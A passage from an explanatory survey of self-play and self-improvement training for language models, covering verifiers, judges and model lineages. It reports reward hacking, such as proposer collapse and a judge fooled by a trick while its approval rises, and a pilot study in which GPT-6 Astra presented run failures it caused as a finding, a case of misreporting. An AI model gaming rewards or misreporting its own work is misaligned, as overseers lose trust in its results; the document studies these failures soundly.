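A proposer can slowly learn to earn rewards with useless problems, which short training runs may not reveal. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system designed for much longer training. Its fixed goal is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, ranging from school to undergraduate level. All three of its roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning in Lean.

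In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every statement. For each one it has never proved, the proposer writes a related but easier statement, and the solver makes eight attempts at that too. The third role, the guide, grades how useful the new statement looks. The solver then learns from its correct proofs, leaving out statements that it proves more than half the time. The proposer's reward is

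$$R_{\text{synth}}=R_{\text{solve}}\cdot R_{\text{guide}}$$

If the solver proves the new statement in a share $s$ of its attempts, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide's grade is

$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

The guide scores relevance from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4, and sets redundancy to 1 if the statement contains unnecessary assumptions. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole grade zero. Suppose the solver proves a new statement in two of eight attempts. If the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, the grade is 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. An equally difficult statement gets a reward of zero if its conclusion is tangled enough to score 3 or 4 for complexity.

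The researchers compared this system with the best of three forms of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 3,323 statements. They counted the statements each system had proved at least once and fitted an S-shaped curve to each total, as Khatri and colleagues had done for RLVR. The self-play curve had a 7% higher ceiling, and the self-play system passed the ceiling for ordinary reinforcement learning within 80 rounds.

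Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of the statements in 4 million attempts. Self-play proved almost 10% of these, but took 8 million attempts. It made steady progress on them from the start, so the extra attempts are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight model had proved more of the statements than DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight prover did with four attempts at each. The small model had made about 1,600 attempts at every statement and trained on its successes, so it isn't necessarily the better prover in general. Its result shows that a small model can improve a lot on a particular set of problems if it has a checker and enough time to practise.

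Without the guide, the proposer's statements got worse. Eventually, more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with less than 10% of the original statements, and the conclusions became almost ten times as long. These statements were hard enough to earn a reward, and the solver could prove more of them than of the guided proposer's statements, but they helped less with the original problems. Researchers call this proposer collapse. It is a form of reward hacking, because the proposer passes the difficulty test without producing statements that teach the solver much.

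The guide raised the fitted ceiling surprisingly little, from 65.5% to 67.1%. That difference of 1.6 points is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which the researchers advise caution. Showing the proposer the unproved statements mattered more. When the proposer had neither these statements nor the guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A frozen proposer that saw the unproved statements gave an intermediate result, because the solver soon learned to prove most of what it wrote. AlphaProof also used a fixed model to write the variants it trained on.

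The solver also has to keep some variety in its proofs. With another common training method, its entropy collapsed, and it proved most statements either every time or never. Almost no statements then earned the proposer a reward, so the proposer stopped learning.

The guide's judgement came partly from people. During a long trial run, the researchers repeatedly read the generated statements and changed the guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found. They also used examples from GPT-4.1 mini to show it how to format its grades. People had supplied the original mathematics problems, and only the Lean checker tested whether a proof was correct. The guide never learned, but Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will require one that does, because the most useful kinds of practice problem will change as the solver improves.

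### Learnable information

These failures have a common explanation, according to the paper behind the *Position* slides, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026). Each round produces more data, but the data may contain nothing more that the model can learn. The paper separates the two with a standard idea from information theory. For data $X$, it looks for the model $P$ that minimises

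$$|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

$|P|$ is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the information still needed to reproduce the data using the model. The length of the best model measures the learnable information, and the remainder looks like noise.

A million copies of "2 + 2 = 4" need only a tiny model and leave almost no remainder. A million coin tosses also need only a tiny model, because no pattern helps to predict them, but they leave a million bits of noise. A model can learn little from either. Good training data lies between these extremes and has patterns to find. How much there is to learn also depends on the learner, since the search for $P$ covers only models of limited size and computing time. Data that looks random to a small model may have structure that a larger one can learn.

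A model can learn from problems it wrote itself partly because computation can make the information already in its weights easier to use, even though it adds no information in the usual sense. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than finding them from their product. A proposer can create such a problem and its answer with little computation, and the solver may learn something from working backwards. Absolute Zero does this when it runs a program and asks the solver to find the input from its output.

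Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend three remedies: passing the solver's progress back to the proposer and verifier, increasing the model's capacity as training continues, and adding outside information. Results with frozen proposers in Tool-R0 and Self-Guided Self-Play support the first. The evidence for the second is less direct. Larger models gained more in Absolute Zero and kept improving for longer in Tool-R0, but neither system enlarged a model during training.

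Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turned the diagnosis into a measurement. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then compare how hard it finds the next round's text to predict:

$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the text from round $t$, and $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average prediction error on it. If the error is 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new, $C_t$ is 0.3, which means the new round contains something the previous one did not. A value near zero means the loop is mostly repeating itself.

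The researchers ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The table gives the results for 500 test problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Different correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
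| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

After round 4, the model lost both accuracy and variety. All six methods in the experiment followed a similar course, and in each, $C_t$ fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once $C_t$ had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule.

$C_t$ works well as a warning sign, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of a decline. R-Zero also trains on answers chosen by majority vote, and wrong answers could produce a similar decline. $C_t$ also measures novelty rather than usefulness. Random text would score highly because it is hard to predict, and an unguided proposer's tangled statements might also have scored highly when they first appeared.

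Wang and colleagues tested the third remedy more directly by adding outside examples after the loop had stopped. They chose examples that were new to the model and resembled problems it got wrong. The model's average mathematics score rose from 53.6 to 55.7.

### Stepping stones to unsolved problems

If learnable information depends on the learner, a model might be able to write problems that prepare it for others it cannot yet solve. Sundaram's *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability* describes SOAR, a system that tests this. The researchers collected mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, and direct reinforcement learning on them stalled.

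SOAR makes two copies of the model, a teacher that proposes problems and a student that solves them. The teacher writes a small set of questions with answers, and the student trains on them for a few steps. The teacher earns a reward only if the student then does better on the real problems. When the teacher's rewards have been high enough for a while, the improved student becomes the new starting point, and the system saves the questions that helped.

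Training on the saved questions together with the hard problems got the student past the plateau. Training directly on the hard problems with more computation did not help the student as much. The teacher became no better at solving the hard problems, so a model can learn to write useful practice questions without getting better at the problems they prepare a student to solve.

The teacher gave wrong answers to many of the useful questions. For example, it gave 3 as the value of $x$ in an equation with two unknowns. Sundaram also trained a teacher with the usual reward for writing questions of middling difficulty. Its answers were correct more often, but its questions were less varied and helped the student less. For a student that was making no progress, clear and varied questions seem to have mattered more than correct answers.

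The result fits the idea of learnable information but adds a condition. SOAR found questions that the student could learn from without bringing in new practice material, so learning can continue even when the supply of information is closed. But the loop was not completely closed, because the teacher's reward depended on hard problems and answers that people had supplied. SOAR's reward measures whether answering a question helped the student, while a middling-difficulty reward depends only on whether the solver can sometimes answer it. The guide in Self-Guided Self-Play is also meant to predict whether a question will help, by reading it.

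SOAR does not establish whether the student gained a new ability. The student may already have been able to solve some of the problems it had failed 128 times, and Sundaram thinks the method gives the model access to knowledge it already had but could not use. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every reward requires training and testing a student.

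## Whether progress needs an exact verifier

SOAR's student learned from practice questions with wrong answers, but its teacher's reward depended on correct answers to the real problems. The other loops that kept improving for a long time also had an outside check, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or an answer key. Most human work has no such check. For example, no program can reliably decide whether an essay is good or whether a research plan is worth two years of effort. If loops need exact verifiers, they won't work in most fields.

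### Four properties of a verifier

Accuracy is how often a verifier is right about ordinary attempts. Cost is the money and time each verdict takes. Coverage is how much of what people care about the verifier checks. Resistance to being fooled is how accurate the verifier remains once a model has trained to score well on it.

A verifier can be accurate and still easy to fool. A spam filter may classify 99% of ordinary mail correctly, yet fail against a sender who keeps testing messages on it until one gets through. Training a model on a verifier's verdicts has a similar effect, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

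| What judges the work | Accuracy | Cost | Coverage | Resistance to being fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a board game | Exact | Almost nothing | Results of the games played | Very high |
| Lean, for proofs | Exact | Low | The statement as written in Lean | Very high |
| Software tests | High if the tests are good | Usually low | The cases tested | Moderate |
| Laboratory experiments | Limited by noise and error | High, often slow | Whatever the instruments measure | High for the measurement, lower for its meaning |
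| A person or model judging essays | Moderate, since judges disagree | Low for a model, higher for a person | Broad but vague | Low |
| Expert opinion on research plans | Often unknown for years | Moderate | Broad but vague | Low |

A verifiable domain is a field in which a program can recognise correct results automatically, reliably and with little computation. Board games and formal proofs qualify, and much of programming comes close. Even in these domains, some errors go uncorrected. KataGo misjudged surrounded rings of stones, even though the rules of Go determine the winner exactly, because those positions hardly ever came up in self-play. Lean can also accept a valid proof of a mistranslated problem, which may not solve the original one.

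Reward hacking means scoring well with a verifier without doing what the verifier was meant to measure. If the tests for a sorting program use only five lists, a model can pass them with code that recognises those lists and returns stored answers. Proposers that wrote tangled but solvable statements did something similar. Experiments are harder to game, since training a model doesn't change how a chemical behaves, but a drug can still improve a blood test result without helping the patient.

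### Can a model learn from its own output?

The strong claim about verifiers is that no training loop can take a model past what it already knows without an external check. This claim depends on three premises: a model's output contains no new information, a model cannot judge answers better than it can produce them, and its errors in judging them accumulate from round to round.

The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, supports the premise about information. It implies that a model's text, however long, can't contain more information about the world than the model's training data and prompts did. But computation can make that information easier to use, which the idea of learnable information allows for. The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* uses chess as an example. Everything in a chess program's games follows from the rules, yet a network trained on those games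 can learn to play well without searching.

Whether the strong claim is true therefore depends on what "knows" means. If a model knows everything it could work out with unlimited time, then a program given only the rules of chess already knows perfect chess, and the claim is true but nearly trivial. If a model knows only what it can answer immediately, extra computation can take it further, as long as something selects the better results.

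When each model trains on its predecessor's answers without any selection, the models tend to get worse. Suppose a model gives a certain correct answer 1% of the time, and its successor trains only on 100 of its answers. There is a 37% chance that the correct answer is missing from all 100, leaving the successor no example of it to learn from. Over many generations, rare answers disappear and errors remain, which is called model collapse.

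This kind of collapse requires unusual conditions. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* points out that developers never throw away all their original data and train only on random output from the previous model. People also choose which outputs to publish, and they correct and comment on them. Someone who picks the best of 1,024 outputs adds up to 10 bits of information, because $\log_2 1024=10$. Unselected model text may still do some harm, which is why DeepSeek filtered its web data.

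### The generation–verification gap

A model can improve by selecting among its own answers only if it judges them better than chance. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much such selection helps. For a model $f$ that writes answers and a model $g$ that judges them, they define the generation–verification gap as

$$\operatorname{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

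$J(f)$ is the average score of all the answers. $\hat u_g$ is the judge's rating of an answer, and $w$ turns that rating into a weight, often 1 for answers to keep and 0 for the rest. The first term is therefore the average score after selection. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 55% of those it keeps are correct, the gap is 15 points. Training on the selected answers raises the next model's score by about that gap, minus any of that gain the next model doesn't learn.

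Song and colleagues tested models from several families, using each model to both generate and score its answers. On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point for every model in the Qwen-2 family, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. A trivia answer contains no working to check, so a model that gets the fact wrong usually can't detect the error.

On small sudoku puzzles, selection nearly tripled the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy, from about 9% to 26%, but the smaller models gained almost nothing. Checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, which is much easier than solving the puzzle, but a model must still be able to do it. Selection usually didn't improve very small models' accuracy in mathematics either.

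In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could answer the corresponding question, which is a different kind of gap. This does not contradict the trivia result, because recognition helps a loop only if the right answer is among the model's attempts, and a model that can recognise a name may never produce it.

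When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A loop with such a judge could not reliably remove outdated answers. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish an aesthetic gap, as when a person can recognise great prose but not write it. A loop would need this gap to improve essays, and it is much harder to measure because there is no agreed score.

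A model can therefore judge better than it produces in some fields, but only slightly, if at all, in others. Even where this gap exists, it may not last. Song and colleagues had models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights select from their own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, trained the models on the selected answers, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. When given many attempts, the trained models also found fewer correct solutions than before, perhaps because they had rejected answers that were rare but right.

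### How a useful judge goes wrong

A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 9 of the 10 correct ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. If training reproduces this mixture perfectly, half of the next model's attempts will be correct. Two more rounds would raise the share to 90% and then about 99%.

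If $p$ is the share of correct attempts, $a$ the chance that the judge accepts a correct one and $b$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one, each round gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of a correct answer grow ninefold per round, from 1:9 to 1:1, 9:1 and 81:1. Even a poor judge that accepts 60% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones would raise the model's accuracy from 10% to 90% in 25 rounds.

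The calculation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that one attempt in 1,000 contains a trick that always fools the judge, perhaps a confident tone or an impressive but irrelevant formula, and that the judge treats all other answers as before.

| Rounds of training | Correct attempts (%) | Wrong attempts that use the trick (%) | Attempts the judge accepts (%) |
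|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 18.1 |
| 1 | 49.8 | 0.6 | 50.3 |
| 2 | 89.0 | 1.1 | 82.2 |
| 4 | 98.4 | 1.5 | 90.0 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 7.6 | 90.8 |
| 44 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 95.1 |
| 60 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 98.5 |

The trick hardly matters at first, because removing ordinary mistakes brings much larger gains. Once those mistakes are gone, the judge accepts the trick every time but correct answers only 90% of the time, and this small advantage compounds. The judge's approval rises in every round, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving while its accuracy fell from 98% to 15%. If the judge accepted only 60% of correct answers, the trick would overtake them by the tenth round.

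### Majority votes, examples and self-grading

R-Zero used majority voting on questions it had written itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting on problems written by people. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each problem 32 times and rewarded the attempts that matched the most common answer. This works when the most common answer is already the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, training will reinforce the wrong answer.

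At its peak, accuracy on new competition problems had roughly doubled. On two of the three training sets, the method did about as well as training with known answers. On the third, which was larger (17,398 problems) and more difficult, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because its attempts always agreed, the reward rose sharply as accuracy fell.

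The researchers found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could tell when to stop training from a small set of problems with known answers, only 1% of the total. Training on the easiest third of the problems also helped, even when they judged difficulty by how often the model's answers agreed. They also tried having the original model vote on every problem before training and keeping those answers fixed. This made training much more stable and reached about the same accuracy, so much of the gain probably came from teaching the model to give in one attempt the answers it could already find by voting.

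Another form of self-play uses example answers as a target. The model learns to make the examples more probable than answers by its previous version, which acts as the opponent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this is a kind of imitation. In the ideal case, an earlier version of the method called SPIN makes the update

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_k(y\mid x)^{1-1/\beta}\,\pi^*(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

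where $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $\pi^*$ is the policy behind the examples and $\beta$ controls the size of the step. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the examples favour one of them 90% of the time while the model gives it only 10% of the time. With $\beta=2$, the model's share rises to 50%, then 75%, then 84%. It approaches 90% but never passes it.

The researchers' own version raised Qwen3-4B's average on four general tests from 63.2 to 66.7 in three rounds, and three more rounds brought little improvement. In this form of self-play, the opponent keeps changing but the model is always trained to match the same examples, so it has nothing left to learn once it matches them. In Go, by contrast, a program can learn something new about the game from a better opponent.

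In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model grade its own answers and train on the resulting preferences. Song and colleagues note that this method also levelled off after a few rounds. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba, Gu and colleagues combined self-grading with scores from a separate model trained beforehand to rate answers. One copy of a small Llama model wrote requests that were meant to be difficult, and another answered them. The loop needed no new requests from people, but the separate model supplied most of the reward.

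Some runs degenerated, and with one judge the model learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not the code helped. Kuba and colleagues then added a second score, with a fixed copy of the original model grading each exchange on seven points such as clarity and usefulness. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, though that doesn't mean the model kept improving. In the final comparison, it won 40.6% of contests against the original. An equally good model would win about 33%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on collected requests reached 40.9%.

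### Training a better judge

A rubric splits a vague judgement into smaller ones. For an essay, the criteria might be whether the argument answers the question, whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the writer deals with an obvious objection. A judge checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted total of the results. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as the special case with a single criterion, such as a match with the correct answer.

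Rubrics can improve coverage even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics when the final answer is right. But a rubric contains only what its writer thought of, and a model can learn to satisfy each criterion with empty phrases. The judge's skill also remains a limit.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek tried to keep improving the judge along with the model. Their paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, deals with proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check directly. Mathematicians first scored a sample of a model's proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the judge to reproduce those scores. The judge could give the right score while reporting a mistake that was not in the proof, so they trained a second judge to check whether the reported mistakes were real.

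The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward, apart from a check of the format, is

$$R=0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z$$

$R_Y$ is the judge's score for the proof, and $R_Z$ measures how accurate the self-assessment is. A wrong proof earns 0 if the model calls it perfect and 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults. A perfect proof that the model correctly assesses earns 1. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the judge easily found errors.

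As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, so the researchers had the judge analyse each new proof many times and used the second judge to check the faults it reported. A proof with confirmed faults received a low score, and a proof in which no analysis found a real fault received a 1. The remaining proofs went to human experts or were left out. The scores became training data for the next judge. In the last two rounds, the process needed no human scoring, and its scores agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

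Repeated checking can make a weak judge stronger. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a subtle error, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance of finding it. Extra analyses don't help if the judge can't detect that kind of error at all.

Using a lot of computation for each problem, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on scores from DeepSeek's own judge. They are strong evidence that progress does not require an exact verifier, although DeepSeek first trained the judge on human experts' scores.

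Proofs are a favourable case because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as an error, and confirming a reported error is usually easier than finding one. A critic's complaint that an essay is shallow is much harder to confirm.

Models also tend to favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues. More capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased. So if the same model writes and judges, making it more capable in general may not make its verdicts fairer.

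Human judges are not fully independent of the models they check either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions with two defensible options, a coin toss determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's preferred option in 86% of these decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. More than half later described the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Because both options were defensible, the experiment measured influence rather than error. If developers train models on such judgements, the models may partly be learning from preferences that they or their predecessors gave the judges.

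### From checked tasks to research judgement

The lack of a verifier would matter less if skills learned in mathematics and programming carried over well to tasks that have no verifier. There is some evidence that skills transfer. Training on SPIRAL's simple games improved a model's mathematics, and OpenAI's olympiad model wrote good proofs in ordinary language after general-purpose reinforcement learning. But the first round of RLVR for DeepSeek's R1 raised its AIME score by 15 points and its instruction-following score by only 0.3. The instruction-following score improved much more after DeepSeek added broader examples and rewards for helpfulness.

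Mixing the two kinds of training may work better than relying on transfer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports an experiment in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone.

Many research skills are difficult to check, and several tests of them appeared in late 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work and graded them against the standard for its employees. The models did better at well-defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented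 these failures as an important finding about the models.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports much faster progress at choosing experiments. In the benchmark's eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed model writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best of the human experts with less than half as much computation (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores did not accelerate in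 the same way, so the recent gains were mainly in reaching good results with less computation.

TasteVal's tasks come with a research problem and a score. Models do worse when they must choose the problem or invent a method. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains.

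These results fit the idea that models improve fastest where feedback is quick and clear. A developer could train a model to choose experiments by rewarding it for the scores they produce, whereas the value of a research question may not be clear for years. But the companies have not disclosed how their models learned these skills. The gains on TasteVal could have come from training with such rewards, from transfer or from human examples, and the tests cannot separate these causes.

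### Rewards from real-world consequences

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton proposed basing rewards on what happens after a model acts, rather than on the opinion of a human or model judge. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in its user's heart rate, sleep and activity. Silver and Sutton argue that a person who rates an action before anyone has tried it can reward only what people already recognise as good, so a model trained on such ratings won't discover a better strategy that the raters undervalue.

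Someone still has to decide which measurements matter. Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's feedback could adjust this choice over time, so that a little human judgement would guide a lot of learning from measurements. People can also report consequences themselves, as when someone who has eaten a cake says how it tasted, which is better evidence than an opinion of the recipe. Measurements and reports like these widen the range of possible verifiers well beyond answer keys, but any single measurement can still leave out something the user cares about. An assistant rewarded only for lowering its user's heart rate might recommend that the user stop exercising.

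Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The funding and hires show that investors and researchers take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works outside games.

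The main objection is that real-world feedback is usually slow and expensive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts. If each had used TasteVal's full allowance of 40 hours on an H100 graphics chip, the total would have been 212 million chip hours, more than 500 times what Khatri and colleagues reported for their whole study of reinforcement learning. A medical trial or a new business can take years, and the learner then has to divide credit for a single result among thousands of decisions. Tesauro faced the same problem in backgammon.

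Tesauro's solution was to learn from forecasts between the real results. A research model could do the same by training a judge to predict how an experiment or a business will turn out, using its predictions as quick rewards and correcting it whenever a real result arrives. Such a judge can be fooled in the meantime, so the method depends on real results arriving before the errors grow too large. In the example of the judge with a weakness for one trick, accuracy stayed above 90% from the third round to the 22nd. A few real results during that time could have exposed the trick, provided that they tested the answers the judge scored highest.

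## Whether a model lineage accumulates knowledge as a culture does

People have built up knowledge for thousands of years, even though their ways of checking it were slow and unreliable. They could do this because each generation kept much of what earlier ones had learned and added to it. A model lineage seems to do the same when a successor trains on its predecessor's games or answers. Comparing the two helps show how far a lineage could get without people.

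In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues describe cultural change in Darwinian terms. Variation is the range of practices in a population, selection makes some of them more common than others, and transmission passes them from person to person. All three are easy to find in model lineages.

| | Source of variation | What selects | What the next generation gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Go players | Experiments and analysis | Results, teachers and fashion | Lessons, books and game records |
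| AlphaGo Zero | Random moves and tree search | Results of games | The same weights, slightly changed |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Many attempts at each question | Answer checks and human editors | Text |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models rewriting programs | Automatic tests | A store of programs |

Cumulative culture also has to produce results beyond what one individual could achieve in a lifetime. This criterion is hard to apply to a network, which has no natural lifespan. For example, AlphaGo Zero's longer training run lasted 40 days because DeepMind ended it then.

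### One long life or several short ones

Suppose a developer has enough compute for 50 million training games. One network could play them all, or five networks could play 10 million each, with each new network learning from the one before. If the single network ends up playing just as well as the last of the five, dividing the training into generations has added nothing.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, use this comparison as their test of cultural accumulation. In simplified form, a chain passes if

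$$R_T(\pi_G\mid\pi_{G-1},\ldots,\pi_1)>R_{G\cdot T}(\pi_1)$$

$R$ is the reward a learner earns when tested, $G$ is the number of generations and $T$ is the experience each generation gets. In the example, the left side is the score of the fifth network after its own 10 million games, and the right side is the score of a single network after 50 million.

The researchers used three small tasks: guessing a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order on a grid while seeing only the nearest squares, and finding a short route between cities whose positions were partly hidden. Each new learner started from random weights and shared its environment with a trained learner from the previous generation. It could watch the older learner often at first, then less and less. It earned rewards only for its own results, not for copying.

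The chains passed the test on all three tasks. On the digits, one round of learning from a predecessor was enough to beat a network that had trained alone for the length of five generations. On the grid, the chain beat a single run the length of four rounds. On the routes, two generations were enough to beat a single run the length of five, but later generations added little.

Cook and colleagues attribute the advantage to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to settle on what it learned early and then stop improving. A new network starts without that early learning and can still acquire useful behaviour by observation. Resetting the last two layers of a single network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked better than either alone, so part of the benefit came from discarding what earlier training had fixed. The PaLM 2 experiments also support this, since restarting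 from the base model each round gave better results on an unfamiliar programming test.

Selection may explain some of the advantage too. Each generation had several members, and the next one watched only the best of them. The formula includes only one learner's experience per generation, so it omits the experience used to train the others.

In another version of the experiment, the weights stayed fixed and only the learner's short-term memory changed. Learners first practised alongside a demonstrator that had access to the answer but made mistakes. When the demonstrator was too accurate, learners relied on it too heavily, and the later chains improved less. When it was too random, they never learned to make use of others. A chain therefore needs successors that copy well but also keep exploring on their own.

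Chains of people did not have the same advantage over individuals. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) had 80 people, in ten chains of eight, play ten unfamiliar video games with only two lives in each. After each game, a player could edit the previous player's message and pass it on. The first players completed almost 20 levels in total, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. If one player did badly, the message often survived and the next player recovered.

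A separate group played alone with unlimited lives and, in most games, reached the same level as the chains after roughly the same number of lives. The chains were handicapped because each new player started from the first level, while the solitary players resumed where they had died. Even so, the written messages seem to have prevented most of the loss from replacing the learner, without making the chain better than one long-lived player.

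People have to pass on their knowledge because they die. A network can keep training, so replacing it with a fresh successor helps only if long training causes a problem, such as primacy bias. Silver and colleagues reported smooth progress throughout AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, and no published test has compared that run with a chain of fresh networks given the same number of games.

### Exact copies and shared mistakes

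A developer can copy a network's weights perfectly, whereas people always lose something in teaching. If each generation of people passed on 95% of what it knew and added nothing, about 36% would remain after 20 generations. A developer can also keep old checkpoints and run them years later.

Further training can still overwrite a skill, as happened with endgames in Braun's chess program. The old checkpoint keeps the skill, but this helps the current model only if someone notices the loss and trains the skill again.

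Exact copying also preserves mistakes. Every copy of a KataGo network misjudges the same surrounded rings of stones, while in a population of independent players, someone may see the danger. Brinkmann and colleagues note that biases tend to get stronger when information passes through many similar learners, and that even a very good solution can disappear if it conflicts with a bias the learners share.

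A single lineage can lose good alternatives in the same way. Once training has made a line of play very improbable, the model rarely tries it, even if a later discovery would have made it worthwhile. Human cultures preserve some abandoned ideas in books, or in communities that never adopted the dominant practice. Saved checkpoints could serve a similar purpose, but only if training uses them, as AlphaStar's did by including games against earlier versions.

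Using several different models is another remedy. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a society called POLIS from four language models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights each. The models worked on mathematics problems whose difficulty changed with the group's success rate. In each round, every model proposed solutions, and a solution passed only if all the other models accepted it. The models then ranked the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best went into a shared memory. Once the memory held 1,024 solutions, all four models trained on them.

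Each model's average score on four tests of mathematics and science rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, finishing 2.9 to 6.5 points above the best method in which a model learned alone. The weaker models gained most, perhaps partly by learning from the stronger ones, but the strongest also gained 8.8 points. Some of the advantage over learning alone may come from the extra computation that four models use for proposing and checking.

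Zhuang then removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the average score of the four models.

| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without ranking for quality | 47.8 |
| Without training on the shared solutions | 45.5 |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8 |

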